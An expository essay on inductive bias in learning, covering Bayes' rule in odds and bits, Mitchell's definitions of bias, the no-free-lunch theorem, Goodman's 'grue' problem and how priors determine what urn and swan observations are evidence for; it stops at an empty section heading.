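# Inductive bias and evidence: how a learner's priors determine what it can learn from data

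## What inductive bias, priors and evidence are

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data it has seen. The term comes from machine learning. Statisticians and philosophers discuss much the same thing when they use prior probabilities, and linguists do so when they ask what a child must bring to learning a language.

Suppose someone sees a swan for the first time. It is white, so she guesses that the next one will be white too. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in *Inductive Bias* (2007) that white is a better guess than any other colour, but it does not follow from the observation. One white swan is also compatible with a world in which half of all swans are black. David Hume made this point about induction in general in the eighteenth century. The guess becomes a deduction only if she adds an assumption to the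 data.

The swan-watcher is a learner, which here means anything that uses observations to form expectations about further observations, whether a person, a statistical procedure or a computer program. "All swans are white" is a hypothesis, a possible account of how the observations come about. Her hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses she can represent and so can learn. If it has never occurred to her that plumage might depend on the season, she will not learn that it does, however many swans she sees. Generalization is the step from the swans she has seen to those she has not, and people also use the word for the rule she ends up with.

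### Evidence in odds and bits

Bayes' rule fixes how far an observation should move a learner who attaches probabilities to hypotheses. Her prior is the set of probabilities she holds before seeing the data in question; her posterior is the set she holds afterwards. For two competing hypotheses the rule is shortest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Turing (2015) called this rule the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime manuscript made public long after his death, and illustrated it with figures he supposed were hopelessly inaccurate. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die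 in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die of anything else. For a man who died in bed, the prior odds on heart failure are 1 to 4, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, and the posterior odds are 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

Multiplying ratios gets awkward over many observations, so it helps to take logarithms to base 2. A likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is then one bit of evidence, 4 to 1 is two bits, 1 to 2 is minus one bit, and the rule turns into a sum:

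log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + bits of evidence

Suppose the swan-watcher is weighing "all swans are white" against "each swan is white or black with equal chance". She starts with odds of 1 to 8 on all-white, or −3 bits. A white swan has probability 1 under the all-white hypothesis and 1/2 under the other, so each white swan adds one bit of evidence for all-white. Four white swans take her to −3 + 4 = 1 bit, or odds of 2 to 1, and her probability for all-white rises from 11% to 67%. A single black swan would have ruled out all-white. It is a sharp hypothesis, meaning one that gives high probability to few outcomes, so each outcome tests it strongly.

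The sum is correct only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Four swans from one brood may provide little more evidence than one swan. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, not on their size. In an example from Arbital's web tutorial *Bayes' rule*, 4% of the pearl-bearing oysters in one bay are blue, compared with 8% of the empty ones. In another bay, the figures are 13% and 26%. Blue oysters are about three times as common in the second bay, but in both bays a blue oyster is one bit of evidence against a pearl. If the two percentages within a bay were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the colour would be no evidence.

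Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis improbable. The tutorial gives the example of an HIV screening test used on blood donors, one in 100,000 of whom carries the virus. A positive result favours infection by about 500 to 1. The prior log odds of infection are −16.6 bits and a positive result adds 9, so the odds that a donor who tests positive is infected are still only about 1 to 200. The tutorial cites no source for these figures, but the arithmetic does not depend on their accuracy.

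### Definitions of inductive bias

A learner has to choose the 1 to 8 ratio and the two hypotheses before applying Bayes' rule. Both choices are part of its inductive bias. *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* (Dietterich and Kong, 1995) traces the term to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training data. This definition covers a belief about birds, a limit on what a program can represent, and the order in which the program tries its rules. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) calls the limit a representational bias and the search order a procedural bias.

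Mitchell's later textbook, *Machine Learning*, has a more exact definition, which Yudkowsky's essay takes up: the inductive bias of a learner is the set of assumptions that one must add to the data to turn the learner's outputs into logical deductions. Write L(x, D) for the answer that a learner gives about a new case x after training on data D. Its bias is then any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every new case and whatever the true rule,

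B, D and x together entail L(x, D)

Suppose a program sees one white swan and then predicts that every other swan will be white. Its B is "all swans are the same colour", because with that premise added, the prediction follows logically from the one observation. An outsider can work out the premise from the program's behaviour, even if the programmer never wrote it down or thought of it.

This definition suits learners that give definite answers. A Bayesian reading works better for a learner that gives probabilities, such as a two-in-three chance of white. On this reading, which Yudkowsky calls the more general view, the bias is the learner's prior over sequences of observations, which assigns a probability to every possible series of swans. The table gives three such priors for a series of three swans, each white or black.

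| | Every sequence equally likely | Laplace's rule of succession | All swans one colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three white | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 3 orders with two white | 1/8 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Each of the 3 orders with one white | 1/8 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Three black | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the second is white, after one white | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance that the third is white, after two white | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

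Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next swan is white at (w + 1)/(n + 2) after w white swans out of n. All three priors give the first swan an even chance of being white. After that, the learner with the flat prior stays at one half, the one who follows Laplace changes her estimate gradually, and the one who expects a single colour is certain of the rest after seeing one swan. The prior is the whole column, which fixes both where the learner starts and how she will learn. For this reason Yudkowsky (2007), in *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, denies that the initial one half is the prior.

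A commenter on that essay objected that statisticians would call such an object a model and keep the word "prior" for one component of it. Yudkowsky allowed that this might be so. The choice of word matters little, because the narrower prior, over hypotheses, generates the wider one, over whole sequences of observations. The swan-watcher, for example, gives 1/9 to all-white and 8/9 to half-and-half, so her probability for a run of four white swans is 1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 1/16, or 1/6. The all-white hypothesis contributes 1/9 to that total, which is two thirds of it, the same answer as before. "Prior" can therefore refer to either set of probabilities.

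### Ruling out and ranking

Some biases exclude hypotheses and others only rank them. Dietterich and Kong call a bias absolute when the learner assumes that the true rule definitely belongs to a certain set, and relative when the learner assumes that it is more likely to belong to one set than to another. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of course notes on Mitchell's textbook, calls these restriction bias and preference bias. A prior can express both kinds, by giving an excluded hypothesis probability zero and a low-ranked one a small probability.

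Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, has an example with polynomials that makes the passage from one to the other visible. The task is to fit a curve to some points. A restriction might allow only curves of degree 2. Wilson allows a high degree instead, and adds to the fitting error a penalty

Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. Higher powers cost more, so the best curve contains them only if they improve the fit enough to pay for themselves. If the points lie on a straight line, the straight line wins. When the fitting error is a negative log probability, the penalty amounts to a bell-shaped prior on each coefficient, centred on zero and narrower for each higher power. Squeeze the bells for all powers above 2 until they have no width, and the preference has become the restriction.

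Enough evidence can make an improbable hypothesis probable, but no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. If the odds against a hypothesis are a million to one, its log odds are about −20 bits, and twenty independent observations that each give one bit of evidence in its favor bring it to about even odds. If the learner gives the true hypothesis a prior of zero, its hypothesis space contains no true hypothesis, which is called misspecification.

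Wilson concludes that restricting the hypothesis space is unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and that a learner should admit every hypothesis that could describe the data while preferring simple ones. He compared a degree-2 polynomial, an ordinary degree-15 polynomial and a penalized degree-15 polynomial on three problems of differing complexity. The penalized polynomial matched or beat the others at every training set size. Three toy problems are not enough to establish such a general conclusion, though other work supports it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues for large hypothesis spaces because many solutions are possible in advance, even if few are likely. In a dispute among linguists about language models, critics had objected that any learner is bound by a fixed hypothesis space. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that the inductive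 bias of large neural networks depends more on preferences within that space than on its limits.

### Statistical bias and cognitive bias

In statistics, "bias" means systematic error in an estimator. Dietterich and Kong define a learning algorithm's statistical bias at a point x as the difference between its average prediction at x, taken over many training sets of the same size, and the true value. Variance measures how far individual predictions scatter around that average. The expected squared error, ignoring noise in the test value, is the square of the bias plus the variance. An algorithm that fits straight lines to a sine wave has a statistical bias at every bump, and more data will not remove it.

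Restricting a learner to straight lines is an inductive bias. If the data has bumps, the line will systematically miss them, and this systematic error is statistical bias. If the data lay along a line, the same restriction would cause no systematic error. Yudkowsky says that statistical bias gives a direction to errors, while inductive bias gives a direction to changes of belief. He adds that statistical bias is never good in itself, though people may accept some of it in exchange for a benefit such as lower variance.

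A cognitive bias, in psychology, is a systematic error in human judgment. In anchoring, for example, people asked to estimate a quantity drift towards a number they have just heard, even when they know it is irrelevant. An inductive bias is not necessarily an error, since every learner that generalizes has one.

### Strong priors and good priors

In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) call a bias strong to the extent that it leaves few hypotheses to consider, and appropriate to the extent that it leads to correct inferences. In probabilistic terms, a strong prior puts most of its weight on a few hypotheses, whether or not they are true, and a good prior puts high probability on what turns out to be true or to happen.

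Gordon and desJardins give an example in which only the second property matters. A learner has to find out which blocks stay put on a table. It has seen a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. A learner that prefers to describe blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. One that looks only at shape concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit both observations, but the learner that relied on colour will wrongly predict that a small blue sphere stays put.

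Dietterich and Kong measured a case in which the two properties diverge. They tested C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. These trees classify cases by testing one feature at a time, so on a two-feature problem they can draw only horizontal and vertical boundaries. Dietterich and Kong trained C4.5 repeatedly on fresh samples and calculated how many test points each tree got wrong on average. They counted a point as a systematic error if more than half of the trees misclassified it, and attributed the rest of the average error count to variance. For comparison, they ran a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each new point the class of the closest training example.

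| Learner | True boundaries | Mean errors | From statistical bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | Slanted | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| C4.5, kept to small trees | Slanted | 4,476 | 4,281 | 195 |
| Nearest neighbour | Slanted | 2,074 | 377 | 1,697 |
| C4.5 | Horizontal and vertical | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Restricting C4.5 to small trees strengthened its bias. Its results varied much less from one sample to the next but were much less accurate, because the trees now consistently gave the same wrong answer. Nearest neighbour has a weak bias and can represent boundaries of any shape, and its errors came mostly from variation between samples. The last row shows C4.5 with large trees allowed, as in the first row, but on a different problem. These artificial problems were designed to show the contrast, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what happens in practice. The results do show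 that C4.5's bias can't be judged good or bad without considering the problem it is applied to.

Probabilities must sum to one, so a learner who gives more probability to some hypotheses must give less to others. If exactly one of sixteen hypotheses is true, an even prior gives it odds of 1 to 15, and about four bits of evidence make it as probable as all the others combined. A learner who puts 99% on one hypothesis and spreads the rest evenly needs no evidence to reach that point if she has picked the true one. If she has picked a false one, the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,500, and she needs between ten and eleven bits.

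You can tell how strong a prior is by examining the prior alone, but whether it is good depends on the world. The learner often has to find that out from the same data she hoped the prior would help her interpret. In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky compares a prior to a camera and observations to light. A good camera needs less light, but nearly all of the picture still comes from the light. This raises the questions of in what sense a prior can help a learner learn more from the same evidence, and whether that helps where tests are scarce. Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are a hard case because each can be tested only once.

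## Why a learner with no bias cannot generalize

A learner with no bias can remember what it has seen, but it can only guess about everything else. Tom Mitchell worked this out in his 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner therefore needs some prior to generalize, even though that prior may be wrong.

### Mitchell's argument

Suppose the swan-watcher describes swans by five yes-or-no features: adult, male, wild, northern, and seen in summer. These features give 2⁵ = 32 kinds of swan. Assume for simplicity that all swans of one kind are the same colour, white or black. She wants to learn which kinds are white, so each generalization specifies a set of white kinds. Each kind is either in the set or not, so there are 2³² possible generalizations, about 4.3 billion.

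Mitchell's "version space" is the set of all generalizations that the learner can express and that fit the data so far. Each observation removes the generalizations that conflict with it. When all the remaining ones agree on the colour of a kind of swan the learner has never seen, she can predict that colour without choosing among them.

An unbiased learner can express all 2³² sets. For any kind of swan she has not seen, such as young wild males in the southern winter, each generalization in her version space either includes that kind or excludes it. Switching between the two gives another set she can express, and it fits the data just as well because her data include no swan of that kind. The version space therefore consists of pairs that differ only on that kind, so exactly half of its members include it and a vote among them is a tie.

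More data do not break the tie, because each new kind she sees halves the version space but leaves the remaining generalizations evenly split on every kind she has not seen. After 31 kinds she has two generalizations left, and they disagree about the thirty-second. She would do as well with a lookup table of the kinds she has seen and their colours. Utgoff and Mitchell say that a learner without bias classifies unobserved cases no better than chance.

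Suppose she can now consider only conjunctive rules, such as "adult and wild". Each rule describes the white swans by requiring, forbidding or ignoring each of the five features, so there are 3⁵ = 243 rules, about one for every 18 million of the original sets. She sees a white swan that is adult, wild, male and northern, in summer, and another that is adult, wild, female and southern, in winter. Any rule that fits both must ignore sex, hemisphere and season, and only four rules fit: "adult and wild", "adult", "wild", and the rule with no conditions. All four include all eight kinds of wild adult swan, so the two observations determine the colour of six kinds she has never seen. In the unbiased language, 2³⁰ sets fit the same observations, and each of the six kinds is missing from half of them.

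Mitchell's tie depends on giving each generalization one vote. A learner that can express every generalization can still break the tie by giving some more weight than others, for example those with short descriptions. But those weights do not come from the data, so they are also a bias by Mitchell's definition.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell's learner does not choose among generalizations. Whether a learner that does choose would do better depends on the world. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared all possible learning methods over all possible target functions, giving each function the same weight. A target function is the true assignment of labels to inputs, such as colours to kinds of swan. He counted errors only on inputs outside the training data, so that methods got no credit for memorizing, and scored each wrong label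 as one error. Under these conditions every method has the same expected error, which is one half when there are two labels. The result can fail with some other ways of scoring errors.

An example with three swans shows why a learner with no bias cannot generalize. The learner sees the colours of two swans and guesses the colour of the third. The table lists all eight target functions and three methods.

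| First swan (seen) | Second swan (seen) | Third swan (unseen) | Guess the second swan's colour | Guess the opposite colour | Always guess white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | White | Right | Wrong | Right |
| White | White | Black | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| White | Black | White | Wrong | Right | Right |
| White | Black | Black | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Black | White | White | Right | Wrong | Right |
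| Black | White | Black | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Black | Black | White | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Black | Black | Black | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Right in all | | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Whatever colours the first two swans are, two target functions remain, and they give the third swan opposite colours. A method chooses a guess about the third swan for each of the four pairs of colours the learner might see, so there are 2⁴ = 16 methods. Each is right for four of the eight target functions.

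The same thing is visible in a formula. Let p be the chance that a method guesses white after seeing the data, and q the chance that the unseen swan is white, given the same data. The guess is then right with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q is 1/2, this comes to 1/2 for every p, so the method makes no difference. If q is 9/10, a method that guesses white is right nine times in ten. Wolpert (2020) gives the general version in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, where performance is an inner product of a vector describing the method and a vector describing the world. The method does well to the extent that the two vectors align.

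The theorem also applies to the choice between cross-validation and its opposite. In cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learning methods, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Under Wolpert's conditions, the two do equally well on average. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, but he says nobody has formalized the assumption that would justify cross-validation.

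### The prior that never learns

Equal weight on all target functions is itself a prior. Put the swans in any order, and each target function becomes a sequence of colours, so Wolpert's weighting is the flat prior over sequences, under which a learner's estimate stays at one half. It is also the prior with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a learner is, in bits:

H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), summed over all sequences s

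For n swans there are 2ⁿ sequences, and H reaches its maximum of n bits when each has probability 2⁻ⁿ. After any n swans, the probability that the next one is white is then 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ divided by 2⁻ⁿ, or 1/2. In *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky remarks that a learner with this prior stays as ignorant as it began and does not even learn anything wrong.

The flat prior over sequences is not neutral, because it makes some proportions of white swans much more likely than others. For a hundred swans, it gives a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 are white. Laplace's rule, which makes every number of white swans from 0 to 100 equally likely, gives the same range a 21% chance. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) cites the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who calls people with this flat prior strongly biased, because they are certain in advance that the world is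 irregular.

An uneven prior can also block learning. In an example that Yudkowsky takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a monkey fills an urn with ten balls, independently choosing red with probability 1/4 or white with probability 3/4 for each. Someone who knows this and draws three red balls should still give the next one a 1/4 chance of being red. She has a reason to guess white, which she did not have under the flat prior, but she has learned nothing from the draws about the remaining balls, because the colors are independent. To learn about unseen cases from seen ones, she needs a prior in which they are dependent.

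### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

Hume asked, "What is the foundation of all conclusions from experience?" (quoted in Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*). Nobody can deduce that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, because there is no contradiction in their being different. The past success of induction does not justify it either, since concluding that it will keep working requires another induction. Someone who expects every pattern to reverse could use the same circular reasoning to argue that her rule will succeed next time because it has always failed before.

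Sterkenburg and Grünwald see the no-free-lunch results as versions of the deductive half of Hume's argument, that for any method there are logically possible worlds in which it does badly. The theorems leave open whether experience could justify a method, so the sceptical conclusion also needs Hume's charge of circularity.

In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even granting that the future will resemble the past is not enough to settle a prediction. Let t be a future date. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green and, since t has not yet come, also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit all past observations equally well, but the first rule predicts that an emerald that comes out of the ground after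 t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. The grue rule doesn't require any emerald to change colour, because the ones that miners find after t would have been blue all along.

A green emerald found before t has the same probability under both rules. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which is zero bits of evidence, and even a million such emeralds leave the prior odds between the rules unchanged. The first emerald found after t will refute at least one of the rules, but until then a learner can favor one over the other only through its bias.

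Goodman argued that "grue", whose definition mentions a date, seems artificial only to people who start with "green" and "blue". Let *bleen* apply to things examined before t that are blue, and to other things that are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it. Which rule is simpler therefore depends on the language it is written in. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have already used for many predictions, such as "green", but that preference is itself an inductive bias.

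In Mitchell's unbiased language, every rule has a grue-like counterpart that agrees with it on all the observed cases and disagrees with it on all the others. People rarely notice these counterparts because their biases exclude them from consideration.

### How far the theorem reaches

The obvious objection to Wolpert's theorem is that it weights all target functions equally. By 2020 he was describing the equal weighting as a tool for comparing methods, not a claim about the world. He also warned that a non-uniform world would not by itself justify preferring a particular method, because the non-uniformity might favour a different one. When he averaged over all possible priors instead of all target functions, the methods tied again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the equal weighting from target functions to priors, where Wolpert still has to justify it. They seem right,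 because it is no easier to establish in advance that the world favours no method than that it favours a particular one.

The part of the theorem that still holds does not depend on a weighting. Suppose a learner sees certain kinds of swan and their colours, then predicts the colours of the rest. If every remaining kind has the opposite colour to the one the learner predicted, the learner is wrong about all of them, while a method that happened to assume this colouring would be right about all of them. So for any method that takes only data as its input, there is a situation in which it fails and another such method succeeds.

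Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard methods take a second input. The user supplies a model as well as data, and the model contains the bias. One such method, called empirical risk minimization, picks from a user's list F of candidate rules the one with the fewest errors on the training data. If the list is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one source, then

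expected error of the chosen rule − error of the best rule in F ≤ √(ln|F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of rules. With the 243 conjunctive rules and 1,000 swans, the gap is at most about five percentage points, whatever the true colours are. A method that picks the rule with the most training errors comes just as close to the worst rule in F. Relative to a given F, then, there is a clear reason to prefer the ordinary method, and the claim that all methods are equally unjustified is too strong.

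Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind count errors on inputs the learner has already seen, and that converting them into results about unseen inputs requires an assumption about the prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the difference is often negligible. With forty yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common, and a million examples, the error rate over all inputs differs from the rate over unseen inputs by about one in a million on average. They instead reconcile the two results by pointing out that, under equal weighting and with enough data for the guarantee to be tight, the best and worst rules in F will both be wrong about half the time, so reliably finding the best one doesn't help.

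The guarantee is useful only if the list contains an accurate rule. Suppose a swan is white if it has an odd number of the five features, and all kinds are equally common. Sixteen of the 32 kinds are white. The best conjunctive rule picks out one of them and misses the other fifteen, an error of 47%. The method's error will be close to that, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the user still has to justify the model, and that this leads back to the original problem of induction. They also admit that their separation of model and method fits deep neural networks badly. Such a network can represent almost any function, and much of its bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find simple functions.

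Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, ask whether real data match that preference for simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data in some fixed programming language. A million labels that alternate between white and black have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly do not, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. At most one string in 1,024 has a program that is 11 or more bits shorter than the string itself, however long the string is. Wolpert's equal weighting therefore puts nearly all its weight on labels that have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem for such labels. A classifier can shorten the encoding of random labels only if the classifier itself is about as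 long as the space it saves, which amounts to storing the answers.

Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular datasets and two standard image collections. For most of the tabular datasets and both image collections, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the raw labels. They also trained convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, on tabular data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each feature into a pixel. The resulting images had no spatial structure for the networks to use, but the networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based on how far they could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

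Language models showed a similar preference. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer arithmetic expressions to generate. It could have learned this from human text, but when Goldblum and colleagues generated binary sequences from untrained copies of the older GPT-2 with random weights, simple, repetitive sequences also appeared far more often than complicated ones.

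This is decent evidence that one broad bias can work for many problems, without engineers designing a new one for each. It probably overstates somewhat how regular the world is, because people tend to collect and publish data when they expect to find a pattern in them. Repetition is also only one sort of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well.

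The evidence is also consistent with Wolpert's theorem. Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument from Kolmogorov complexity by pointing out that it assumes a prior in favour of short programs and then finds that some methods do better under that prior, which his theorem allows. Goldblum and colleagues add evidence that this prior has suited the problems people have studied so far. Hume's question of whether it will suit the next problem is still open, and so is part of Goodman's. Changing the programming language changes a complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That hardly matters for a large dataset, but the complexities of "green" and "grue" differ by only about the length of a short definition, so a change of language can reverse which of them is simpler.

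Even if we consider only simple worlds, no learner that a computer could run succeeds in all of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1963 proof of this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the colour of the next swan, we can write a second program that runs the first and gives each new swan the opposite colour. The second program is barely longer than the first, so if the predictor is short, the sequence of colours is simple. Yet the predictor gets every colour wrong, even though another short program would get them all right. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable sequence and favours those with short programs. Putnam's proof does not rule it out, but only because no program can compute its predictions exactly.

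## How a prior decides what an observation is evidence for

Two learners that both generalize can draw opposite conclusions from the same observations. In *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky shows this with an urn that holds ten balls, each red or white. Someone draws balls one at a time without putting them back, and the first three are red. The chance that the fourth is red depends on what the learner believed about the urn beforehand.

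### Three red balls

For any prior over sequences, the answer is the probability of four reds in a row divided by the probability of three:

P(fourth red, given three red) = P(RRRR) / P(RRR)

Suppose the learner knows that the urn started with five red balls and five white, and she draws without replacement. Three reds in a row then have probability 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12, and four have probability 1/42. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the fourth ball is red after three reds, which is 2/7. Counting gives the same answer, since two of the seven balls left are red. Each red ball she draws makes the next one less likely to be red.

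Now suppose that someone picked a number p at random between 0 and 1, and then filled the urn by making each ball red with probability p. The learner knows the procedure but not p. For a given p, three reds have probability p³, and averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ p³ dp = 1/4

The same integral with p⁴ gives 1/5 for four reds, so the probability of a fourth red after three reds is 1/5 divided by 1/4, or 4/5. This is Laplace's rule, (3 + 1)/(3 + 2). Each red ball makes high values of p more probable, so the next ball is more likely to be red.

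Jaynes's monkey filled the third urn, making each ball red with a known probability of 1/4. Three reds have probability 1/64 and four have 1/256, so after three reds the probability that the next ball is red is still 1/4. Yudkowsky also describes a longer calculation that gives 1/4, which is to revise the probability of each possible number of red balls, from zero to ten, in light of the three draws and then average the resulting predictions.

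| | Five red, five white | Unknown rate | Known rate of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ball red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three reds in a row | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Four reds in a row | 1/42 | 1/5 | 1/256 |
| Fourth ball red, after three reds | 2/7 | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| Expected red balls in the full urn, before any draw | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The same, after three reds | 5 | 8.6 | 4.75 |

The last two rows show that the same three balls can be evidence about different things. The learner who knew the urn's contents changes only her estimate for the next ball. The learner who knew the monkey's rate nearly doubles her estimate of how many red balls the urn started with, but learns nothing about the next ball.

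In *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky starts all three learners at 1/2, which for the monkey means a rate of 1/2. After three reds, their estimates are 2/7, 4/5 and 1/2. As with the three swan priors, the direction and size of the change depend on the prior over sequences, not on the first estimate.

Someone who knows nothing about the urn still has to choose between such priors, and her ignorance does not settle the choice. Sven Neth compares the flat prior over sequences with one that gives every possible number of green emeralds the same probability. If the first 99 of 100 emeralds are green, the probability that the last one is green is still 1/2 under the flat prior over sequences, but 100/101 under the other. George Boole noticed the flat prior's failure to learn in 1854.

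A commenter on *Inductive Bias* pointed out that people usually don't know how the balls got into the urn. Yudkowsky's answer was to average the three priors, with a weight of one third each, which gives another prior over sequences. In the version where the monkey's rate is 1/2, the first ball doesn't favor any account of the urn, because all three gave red the same chance. After three reds, the weights are 2/11 for the five-and-five urn, 6/11 for the unknown rate and 3/11 for the monkey, and the chance of a fourth red is 62%. If the first five balls had come out red, white, white, red, red, the five-and-five urn would have the largest weight, 45%.

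Yudkowsky insists in the same discussion that priors don't update. Another commenter had given the example of John, a colleague who is on time for 30% of meetings. After John is reprimanded, the commenter puts his chance of being on time at 95%, and wanted to call this a change in the prior. On Yudkowsky's view, the prior already included a 95% chance that John would be on time if reprimanded, and the reprimand only made that the relevant number. Many statisticians do speak of updating a prior, and the calculation is the same either way.

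### Observations a learner cannot use

A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes the French physicist Pierre Duhem making this point about light. Light might be a swarm of projectiles or a vibration in some medium, but Duhem asked why an experiment that refutes one should prove the other, when light could be something else altogether. Suppose an experiment's result had a 90% probability if light were waves and 1% if it were projectiles. A physicist who considers only these two hypotheses, and starts from even odds, should become 99% confident of waves. Her arithmetic is correct, but physicists now describe light with quantum theory, which fits neither picture.

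The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), calling it the problem of unconceived alternatives. As Votsis summarizes it in a review, scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held. If that happened to past scientists, it is probably happening to present ones. The problem is serious because science relies so much on elimination, in which researchers rule out a theory's rivals and accept what remains. Elimination can lead to the truth only if the true theory was among those considered. Konstantinou (2022), in a seminar handout on the book, says that eliminative inferences pervade science and that no account of confirmation can do without them.

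Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies that the risk varies between theories, depending on the structure of the scientific community and how much time has passed since the theory first appeared, among other things. For example, suppose there is an even chance that a good rival exists. If many people have searched for one and would have had an 80% chance of finding it, their failure lowers the probability of a rival from 50% to 17%. If hardly anyone has looked, and the chance of finding it was 10%, the probability falls only to 47%. Dellsén's reply seems right but incomplete, because someone still has to estimate how likely scientists are to think of an idea that nobody has yet had.

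A cautious physicist might reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Suppose she gives it 10% and splits the rest evenly between waves and projectiles. To update on the experiment, she needs to know how probable the result was if the truth is something she hasn't thought of, but that hypothesis is too vague to imply a probability. If she chooses 0, her 10% falls to 0, and if she chooses 1, it rises to about 20%. The reserve can keep her from becoming certain of waves, but the experiment doesn't determine how she should update it.

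Adding a hypothesis can also change what the old evidence supports. A reader of *Priors as Mathematical Objects* recalls Jaynes's example of data that seem to show psychokinesis, the power to move things by thought. A sceptic who sees the data will think of fraud, but a career psychic researcher may not. Suppose that chance would produce the data one time in ten billion, while either psychokinesis or fraud would produce them for certain. Suppose also that the prior probability is one in a million for psychokinesis and one in a thousand for fraud. If psychokinesis and chance are the only hypotheses considered, the posterior odds favour psychokinesis by 10,000 to 1. Adding fraud lowers the probability of psychokinesis to about 0.1%.

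Data also can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that the learner has thought of but given a prior of zero, though they can make a hypothesis with a tiny prior probable. In Yudkowsky's *Inductive prior*, a coin lands heads thirty times in a row, and a learner with the flat prior over sequences still gives the next toss an even chance of heads. Suppose she had given Laplace's rule a weight of one in a million and the flat prior the rest. Thirty heads have probability 1/31 under Laplace's rule and about one in a billion under the flat prior. Her odds would be about 35 to 1 in favour of Laplace's rule, and she would give another head a probability of about 96%.

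Finally, an observation cannot help a learner decide between hypotheses that gave it the same probability, as with green emeralds and the "grue" rule. Sometimes a later or different observation will help. The first ball did not help her decide between the three accounts of the urn, but the second would, because the probability of another red after the first is 4/9, 2/3 or 1/2, depending on the account. In other cases, no possible observation would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws predict exactly the same observations if it is moving at a constant velocity in some direction. No measurement made within the universe could favour one velocity over another, so a physicist will keep whatever odds she gave them at the start.

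### How one observation can move two people apart

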